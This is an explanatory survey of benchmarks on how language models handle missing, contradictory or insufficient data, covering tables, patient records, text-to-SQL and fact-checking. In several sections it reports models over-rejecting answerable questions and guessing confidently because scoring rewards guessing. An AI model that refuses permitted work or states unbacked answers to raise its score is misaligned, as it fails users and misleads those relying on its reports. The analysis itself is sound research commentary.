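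*TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns school-level word problems into tables. For example, a question about a dance teacher's weekly income leaves out the numbers, and the model has to find them in her row. In 500 flawed tables, a necessary value is missing, and in another 500, an added value contradicts the others. The researchers told the models that the table might have omissions and measured how often the models rejected the question. They also tested the models on sound tables, without the warning.

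| Model | Rejected, value missing | Rejected, values contradictory | Accuracy on sound tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.8% | 68.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 21.1% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.6% | 27.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0% | 6.8% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 53.6% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.2% | 69.6% | 26.5% |

Qwen2.5 3B rejects questions on flawed tables about as often as DeepSeek v3 and far more often than the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Tian and colleagues attribute the apparent caution of some small models to their tendency to reject most questions. The last column is consistent with this explanation. DeepSeek v3 solved 87% of the problems on sound tables, so it can't have rejected more than 13% of them. Qwen2.5 3B could have rejected as many as 74%, about the same as its rejection rate on flawed tables.

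These limits are rough, because many of the small model's failures were surely wrong answers and because the warning changes how models behave. Every model became less accurate on sound tables when given a warning. Like NEI recall, a rejection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, which here is the share of sound tables that the model rejects under the same warning.

Contradictions were again harder than missing values. Fifteen of the 18 models rejected them less often, and GPT-4 rejected them about a quarter as often. The warning mentioned omissions, which may have contributed. Still, the models did much better on contradictions in TabularMath than in TrustDABench. A TabularMath table has about 90 cells, all visible in the prompt, whereas some TrustDABench files have thousands of rows that a model can read only through its own code.

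### Repair, exclude or refuse

Some questions can still be answered from a flawed table. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) studies questions that a careful analyst could answer even though the tables contain blanks, impossible values, outliers, inconsistent formats and contradictions. The model should correct a flawed value if the rest of the table shows what it should be, and otherwise leave out that row and answer from the others.

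This rule conflicts with the one in TrustDABench. One of its tasks asks for the average number and average value of transactions "for records with transaction data". An edit blanked the transaction amount for one of the 21 suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the other 20 amounts, and Shi and colleagues counted this as a failure because the full average is unknown. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, leaving out the incomplete record would be correct, and the wording of the question partly supports this. A company that uses a model for such work has to choose a rule and state it in the prompt. Under either rule, the model should report that it left a supplier out.

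Zhang and colleagues tested whether the position of an error affects a model's chance of finding it. In 60 tables, they moved the rows with relevant errors from the top to the bottom without changing any values. When the models read the table directly, GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows 43.9% of the time when they were at the top and 60.6% when they were at the bottom. Qwen Plus rose from 61.1% to 72.8%, and MiniMax-M2.5 from 47.8% to 59.4%. All three did worse when the faulty rows were far apart.

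The researchers tested 154 questions on three versions of the tables: the originals, copies with every relevant error marked, and copies with those errors repaired. Marking the errors changed accuracy little. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones. Some gap is unsurprising, since the repaired tables leave only the calculation. But a gap this large means that a model can have the exact location of the errors and still fail to handle them correctly, as GPT-5.5 did with the two "Total Score" columns.

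Of the remedies tested, the best combined several shuffled copies of the table with explicit instructions for handling errors. It raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models but required extra computation.

### VeriFact and statements about patients

Doctors have to act on patient records, which have the same gaps as spreadsheets. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's own notes. The researchers used 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, one that a clinician wrote at the time and one that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. The researchers split both summaries into sentences and, separately, into claims that each state one fact.

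This produced 13,290 statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a later release of the data, has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from newer models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

For each statement, VeriFact searches the notes for up to 50 related facts, and Llama 3.1 70B then chooses one of three labels:

- **Supported** means that the record fully backs the statement.
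- **Not supported** means that the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- **Not addressed** means that the record doesn't mention it.

"Not supported" is therefore broader than "refuted". If the notes confirm that a patient had surgery but don't mention the date, a statement that gives both the surgery and its date would count as "not supported" in this benchmark and "not enough information" in most others.

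Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority verdict became its label. The table compares the clinicians' agreement with that of the best version of VeriFact.

| Statements | Two clinicians agree | VeriFact agrees with the majority | Same, with the two negative labels merged | Two clinicians agree, if any chose "not addressed" |
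| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's summary, claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 31.1% |
| Model's summary, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 30.8% |
| Clinician's summary, claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% | 45.7% |
| Clinician's summary, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest from the 92.7% that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this work, but their comparison favours the system. They measured VeriFact against a majority verdict, which removes many individual errors, and each clinician against another individual, who also makes errors. If two clinicians each match the correct label 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree with each other about 0.92 × 0.92 = 85% of the time. So 84.7% agreement between clinicians corresponds to roughly 92% agreement with the majority, about the same as VeriFact on sentences. On the shorter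 claims, the same calculation gives clinicians about 94%, while VeriFact reached 88.8%.

Both the clinicians and the system had trouble with the third label, "not addressed". When at least one of the three clinicians chose it for a statement from the model's summary, agreement was about 31%. If one clinician chooses a label and the other two agree on a different one, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. So the clinician who chose "not addressed" was probably alone much of the time.

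VeriFact tended to answer "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". One version that the researchers examined closely never used "not addressed" for sentences from the model's summaries. Merging the two labels raised agreement on the clinicians' summaries by 12 to 14 points, so much of the disagreement was over whether the record contradicted a statement or just didn't mention it.

In a sample report from the paper, VeriFact labelled a statement about vomiting "not addressed" because the retrieved notes didn't mention vomiting. But it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, "not supported", even though its explanation was that the notes didn't mention that either.

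As with ClaimDB, a verdict also depends on how well the system searches. When VeriFact retrieved 50 facts instead of five, its agreement on claims from the model's summaries rose from 70.9% to 88.8% with the best search method, as it found some facts that had seemed to be missing from the record.

### EHRSQL and the cost of a wrong answer

Hospitals also keep structured databases of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which systems turned questions into SQL queries on such a database or declined to answer. The questions were based on a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital. The team that came second reports in *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024) that the database had 17 tables, with records of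 100 patients from Boston.

Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable. Some came from the poll, where staff had asked for things outside the database despite instructions not to. Two of the organisers and other researchers had already found that simple statistical filters could catch most of these, so Lee and colleagues added harder ones that refer to columns that don't exist or ask for something SQL can't do. They state that a fifth of the questions in every part of the data are unanswerable, but by their counts the share in the training set is only 8.8%. A system tuned to 8.8% would have underestimated how many test questions were unanswerable.

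The reliability score gives 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question and 1 for declining an unanswerable one. Declining an answerable question earns 0. Any wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question, costs *c* points. If a system has *A* correct answers, *U* correct refusals and *W* wrong answers on *N* questions, then

RS(*c*) = (*A* + *U* − *c* × *W*) / *N*

Lee and colleagues published the scores for *c* = 0, *c* = 10 and *c* = *N*. At *c* = *N*, each wrong answer lowers the score by 100 percentage points, so the winner, whose score fell from 88.17% to −711.83%, made exactly eight errors. Readers can calculate every team's error count in the same way, and then its score at any penalty.

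| Team | Wrong answers | Answerable questions declined | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 | *c* = 50 | *c* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 8 | 130 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 74.5 | 53.9 | 19.6 |
| PromptMind | 9 | 194 | 82.6 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| ProbGate | 9 | 202 | 81.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 43.4 | 4.8 |
| KU-DMIS | 15 | 311 | 72.1 | 59.2 | 46.4 | 7.8 | −56.5 |
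| AIRI NLP | 29 | 334 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 19.2 | −55.4 | −179.6 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 27 | 360 | 66.8 | 43.7 | 20.6 | −48.8 | −164.5 |
| Saama Technologies | 20 | 526 | 53.2 | 36.1 | 18.9 | −32.5 | −118.2 |
| Always decline | 0 | 934 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The official penalty was 10, which ranks the teams in the same order as no penalty. LTRC-IIITH overtakes AIRI NLP when the penalty reaches about 12. At 20, a program that declines every question beats both AIRI NLP and Saama Technologies. Although Saama Technologies declined more than half of the answerable questions, at 50 it is ahead of two teams that beat it easily at 10. At 100, no team scores higher than the program that always declines.

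An eighth team, Project PRIMUS, rarely declined to answer and gave 849 wrong answers. Its score fell from 14% with no penalty for wrong answers to −713% with the official penalty.

The right penalty depends on how the answers are used. If a nurse checks each one against the chart, a wrong answer wastes a minute and *c* = 10 may be too high. A penalty of 100 may be too low for a drug dose that staff act on without checking. The choice is harder because the top teams differ by so few errors. ProbGate made nine and the winner eight, and another set of questions could easily reverse that order.

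A system earned a full point for declining an unanswerable question, whether it recognised that the database lacked the data or was only unsure of its query. PromptMind's system answered only when three models agreed, so it could earn the point because the models wrote three different queries. ProbGate's system answered only when its model gave the query a high enough probability.

A newer benchmark for health records, *SCARE* (2025), tests both whether a system can correct faulty SQL queries and whether it can classify questions by whether the database can answer them.

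### What a missing entry can mean

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks claims about a patient, such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours", by querying the patient's record. If the query returns nothing, the claim may remain open even if the search was perfect.

| What may have happened | The claim is | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
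| Nobody gave the drug | False | Confirmation that the medication list is complete |
| A nurse gave it but hasn't recorded it | True | Asking the nurse |
| Another ward or hospital gave it | True | That ward's or hospital's records |
| The record lists the drug under a name that the query missed | True | A search for the names of individual blood thinners |

A better query can rule out only the last possibility. DOSSIER does this with medical reference data, which can identify nitroprusside, for instance, as a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The other three possibilities all produce the same empty result.

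Whether an empty result means "no" depends on the kind of record. Database designers use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating any fact missing from the database as false. This assumption is sensible for a medication list in which staff must enter every dose, but much less so for symptoms, because a doctor may not have asked about a symptom the patient had, or may have left it out of a short note.

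EHRSQL in effect adopts the closed-world assumption for any question its tables can express. If the correct query finds no prescription, an empty result counts as the right answer, and a system that declined to answer because the prescription might be recorded elsewhere would get no credit. VeriFact has a separate label for things the record doesn't mention. A model that treats a missing entry the same way in both benchmarks could therefore be right in one and wrong in the other.

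The VeriFact data show how much a record can leave out. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but none from ordinary wards, the emergency department or outpatient visits. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries had seen such notes and talked to the patients, so many of their statements are labelled "not addressed" even though they are probably true. Chung and colleagues point out that the label covers both hallucinations and new information that a clinician wants to add. They also warn that many statements will get this label if the hospital never imported a patient's earlier records.

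Records can also contain errors. A wrong diagnosis may stay in old notes, or spread by copying and pasting, even after a doctor has corrected it in a newer note. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it could label a statement "supported" based on a known mistake.

A model can avoid some of these problems by reporting where it looked. For example, a doctor can check the statement "The intensive care notes don't mention vomiting", which leaves open whether another department recorded it. Writing "The patient did not vomit" goes beyond the evidence, and the next doctor may take it as a finding if it appears in a discharge summary.

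## What these tests say about hallucination

A wrong verdict can mean that a model invented something, relied on memory or misread a cell. These failures can produce statements that are false about the world, unsupported by the evidence, or both. The examples below use the earlier table of football clubs, and the model must answer from that table alone.

| Error | Example claim | Probable failure | False about the world? | Ungrounded? |
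| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEI called supported | Millfield has the largest stadium of the four. | Invention | Yes, if it really holds 31,000 or fewer | Yes |
| NEI called supported | Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | Recall passed off as reading | No | Yes |
| NEI called refuted | Seaford Albion dates from before 1900. | Absence taken for falsity | Yes, if the club is that old | Yes |
| Supported called NEI | Millfield is the oldest of the four clubs. | A missed cell or excess caution | No | Only if the model misdescribes the table |
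| Supported called refuted | Millfield is the oldest of the four clubs. | Misreading | Yes, if the table is correct | Yes |

Refuted claims that a model calls supported or NEI fail in the same ways as the last two rows.

Most people wouldn't call a mistaken NEI verdict a hallucination, because it contains no claim about Millfield's age. But if the model explains that the table gives no founding year for Millfield, that explanation contradicts the model's input. It would count as a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, but a benchmark that scores only verdicts wouldn't detect it.

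Kalai and colleagues call an answer that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The equivalent error for tables is calling a supported claim refuted. ContraTable showed that this error may come from a remembered fact rather than a misread cell.

The Lisbon claim is true, but the table doesn't establish it, so the model's "supported" verdict is ungrounded. A reader who takes that verdict as a finding from the data will also trust the next one, which may concern a sales figure the model has never seen. The verdict alone doesn't distinguish this case from the invented Millfield one, because the scores record both as "supported" answers where the correct verdict was "not enough information".

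Models also differ greatly in which errors they make. The StructFact counts below come from its published verdicts, and the ClaimDB counts are rough estimates from its recall and precision figures.

| Model and test | NEI called supported or refuted | Settled claims called NEI | Supported and refuted confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, StructFact | 282 (6% of errors) | 1,229 (26%) | 3,165 (68%) |
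| GPT-5-mini, ClaimDB | about 74 (43%) | about 11 (6%) | about 88 (51%) |
| Qwen3 8B, ClaimDB | about 20 (4%) | about 383 (80%) | about 76 (16%) |

If every wrong "supported" or "refuted" counts as ungrounded, GPT-5-mini gave about 162 ungrounded verdicts and Qwen3 8B gave about 96. But GPT-5-mini judged 83% of the claims correctly, compared with 52% for Qwen3 8B. A program that always answered NEI would give no ungrounded verdicts, so a low count means little unless we also know how many settled claims the model called NEI.

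### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, causes models to make false statements. They also argue that the usual way of grading models discourages developers from removing these errors.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, made up of valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Build a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training data and half are random errors. A language model can take this quiz if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

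rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here *δ* is the absolute difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*| / |*E*| is tiny. If a birthday never appears in the training data, no pattern helps the model, and it can do little better than a coin toss on the quiz. Its error rate there is nearly one half, and twice that is nearly one, so almost every such birthday it states will be wrong. The paper also shows, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

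The formula is less informative about verdicts, because each claim has only two wrong ones. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues give a different lower bound on the error rate, 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest quiz error possible for a given type of model. With three verdicts, the multiplier is 4/3. A type of model that can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones has a quiz error of 1/2, so it gets at least two thirds of verdicts wrong, the same as blind guessing. The theory predicts errors on such a test, but not which verdict the model will favour.

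Later training removes many false statements. Kalai and colleagues think the rest persist because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. Letting a model search for evidence doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise the score when the search fails.

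*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The figures in the wrong-answer column below come from subtracting their scores with an error penalty of 1 from the accuracy figures. For the last column, the researchers told the model the value of abstaining in the prompt, and the scores are on a scale where each error subtracts one point.

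| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score with the rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For three of the four models, the remedy removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score. But stating the rule alone didn't make the models abstain often enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by never answering.

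### Objections to the incentive argument

The experiment shows which version of a model scores higher under a given scoring rule, but it doesn't show that scoring rules made these models guess, because the researchers changed the prompts and scores and not the training. Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's website that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for how the training rewards abstention.

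The pretraining result is also limited, because its lower bound applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text, and later training can break that match. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

A more serious objection, at least for tables, is that the incentive argument assumes the model is unsure. Many of the failures in TrustDABench don't look like guesses, because the models gave no sign of noticing the flaw in the data. Penalizing errors would not make a model abstain if it hadn't noticed any reason to be unsure. The misreadings that dominate GPT-4o-mini's errors on StructFact may be similar, although its lower confidence in wrong answers suggests it was unsure about some of them.

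Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which such models are explicitly trained on. One would expect this if the training rewarded only correct final answers, though AbstentionBench doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

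*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Changing what gets rewarded in training could plausibly help with those problems. It would do less when two spreadsheet rows conflict and the model never compared them.

### When NEI earns a point

The proof that guessing always scores better than declining to answer assumes that declining scores zero. In a benchmark with a "not enough information" (NEI) label, NEI earns a full point when it is correct. A model therefore maximizes its expected accuracy by giving the most probable verdict, which is sometimes NEI.

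How much this helps depends on the mix of questions. StructFact has about 19 supported questions for every not-enough-information (NEI) one. A model tuned to that mix should choose NEI over "supported" only if the evidence it sees is more than 19 times as likely for an NEI question as for a supported one. In ClaimDB, where the two are equally common, slight evidence for NEI is enough. StructFact therefore still rewards guessing "supported" or "refuted" in most doubtful cases, much like a test without an NEI verdict.

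When a test includes claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), a model is no longer automatically marked wrong for being cautious. But it can still guess, and it may guess NEI, for instance after a failed search in ClaimDB. To discourage guessing, a test also needs a separate option to abstain and a stated penalty for errors.

### Related passages that don't settle the question

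In ordinary use, a model often searches for passages and writes an answer from them rather than choosing from a list of verdicts. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what happens when those passages are insufficient. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Insufficient contexts include incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory ones, so the category is close to NEI.

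The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested models on 452 questions from FreshQA and 500 each from Musique and HotPotQA, two datasets whose questions require combining facts. In Musique, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

Adding passages made models answer more often, as the share of questions on which they abstained shows.

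| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop in abstentions is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence. After placeholder training, DeBERTa similarly treated related passages as support.

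The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think stored knowledge explains most of this, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, a passage can supply the one step of a multi-step answer that the model doesn't know, and some of the labels were wrong.

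Joren and colleagues count these correct answers as successes, because they allow their ideal model to combine the passages with information from its training. In a data-only test, the answers that relied on training would be ungrounded. The same response can therefore lower the hallucination rate in one study and raise it in another.

A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose the correct answers that models give in those cases. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that it was right, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. The share of correct answers among the questions it still answered rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training models to answer "I don't know" worked less well, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

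### Withholding the evidence from a fact-checker

A more controlled test keeps the claims fixed and removes the evidence that settles them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues did this in November 2026, in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, with 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight. In the ordinary condition, the packet mixed evidence about the claim with passages written for other claims on related topics. In the withheld condition, it contained only the passages for other claims.

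The models could answer supported, refuted, not enough information (NEI) or conflicting evidence. The prompt told them to use only the packet and not to fill gaps from memory. The table shows how often two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family gave a verdict other than NEI.

| Model | With the evidence | With it withheld | Withheld verdicts that matched the reference label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
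| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 27 of 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 17 of 21 |

Pavlíček and colleagues don't call the 43 verdicts hallucinations or report a hallucination rate of 14%, for two reasons. A passage written for another claim may still bear on the one being tested, so the verdict could be grounded. A model may also answer from memory, which breaks the instruction but can still give a true verdict. The high match with the reference labels suggests that one or both happened often. Reading the passages that the models cited for each verdict would help separate these cases from invention.

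The researchers also built a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which two model roles, the proposers, quote evidence for or against a claim and an auditor model checks what the quotations establish. In one clear case of invention, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. With the 9B model in every role, both proposers quoted a real but unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365 as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the system answered "refuted". With the evidence withheld, that version of the Tribunal gave a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, so requiring a real quotation did little to prevent unbacked verdicts.

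The 27B model looks safer in the table, but it was too cautious. It called 59 of the 105 supported claims NEI and got 156 of the 300 verdicts right, compared with 186 for the 9B model. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model answered "supported" and the 27B model answered NEI, which is arguably the better answer to a prompt that asks for evidence of the whole claim.

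The larger model was no better at noticing whether it had evidence, judging by the odds of a decided verdict rather than NEI. With the evidence, the 9B model gave 203 decided verdicts and 93 NEI verdicts, or odds of 2.2 to 1. Without it, the counts were 43 and 257, or 0.17 to 1, so evidence multiplied the odds by about 13. The 27B model gave 146 decided and 151 NEI verdicts with the evidence, and 21 and 279 without it, again a factor of about 13. The two models responded to evidence about equally but differed in how much they required before deciding. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly conclude that the models moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely.

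They also warn against attributing this pattern to model size, because they developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off reasoning. ClaimDB found the opposite pattern, with more capable models tending to avoid the not-enough-information verdict.

### Adding an "unknown" option

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues tested in August 2026 whether models abstain when given the option. They had models judge separately each of the 3,996 answer options for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions from the MedReason dataset. The models used either their stored knowledge or a reasoning trace built from a medical knowledge graph. When using the trace, they were told not to use outside knowledge.

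| Model and evidence | Accuracy, true or false only | Accuracy with "unknown" allowed | Answered "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, stored knowledge | 88.9% | 87.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning trace | 95.6% | 92.9% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stored knowledge | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning trace | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues say the models abstained substantially more often with structured evidence. DeepSeek-R1 did abstain much more often, but even with structured evidence both models gave a definite answer more than 96% of the time.

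"Unknown" here means abstention, not NEI, because every option is either correct or incorrect and "unknown" never earns a point. Allowing it therefore lowered accuracy in three of the four rows, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The prompt printed for a later stage of the study defines "false" as "contradicted or not supported", so a model that follows it will mistake missing evidence for refutation.

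With the reasoning trace, GPT-5.5 lost 2.7 points of accuracy by answering "unknown" on 3.2% of options. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on roughly 84% of the options it declined. Abstaining on these would be worthwhile only if an error did about five times as much harm as a correct answer did good. That may well be true in medicine, but it isn't how accuracy is scored.

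Ranjan and colleagues found that "unknown" answers came with lower confidence, and used them as a signal to look up definitions in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 first wrote its own reasoning trace. The lookup step then raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 96.2%, or about 168 more correct verdicts. Only 64 of these were for options it had first called unknown. The rest came from judging the other options again with a new prompt that said exactly one was correct. So the abstentions helped find questions worth rechecking, but the lookup itself may explain only part of the gain. Repeating the evaluation without the definitions gained only 0.2 points on a sample of 100 questions.

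### Guessing without any data

The most recent figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual questions by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*) and the others in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

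| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate measures how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly, not on all questions. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 24% of all questions. Still, the spread between 4% and 59% shows that a leading model can avoid frequent guessing.

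These figures concern false statements about the world, so they can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon would detect a missing column or whether GPT-6.2 Astra would invent its contents. Knowing that you don't remember a birthday is a different skill from noticing that a table lacks one, and the FACTS results showed that models can rank very differently on recall and on grounding. For instance, GPT-5-mini abstained often enough on SimpleQA to make far fewer errors than OpenAI's o4-mini, yet it missed about 22% of the not-enough-information claims in ClaimDB.

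StructFact and ClaimDB score verdicts, and AA-Omniscience scores closed-book answers. None of them compares a model's NEI verdicts with the unsupported statements the same model makes when it writes freely about the same data. Researchers could test this directly by asking several models for verdicts on claims that a set of tables neither supports nor refutes, then asking the same models to write a report on each table. If the models that missed the most NEI claims also made the most unsupported statements in their reports, an NEI score would be an easy way to predict hallucination in ordinary writing.
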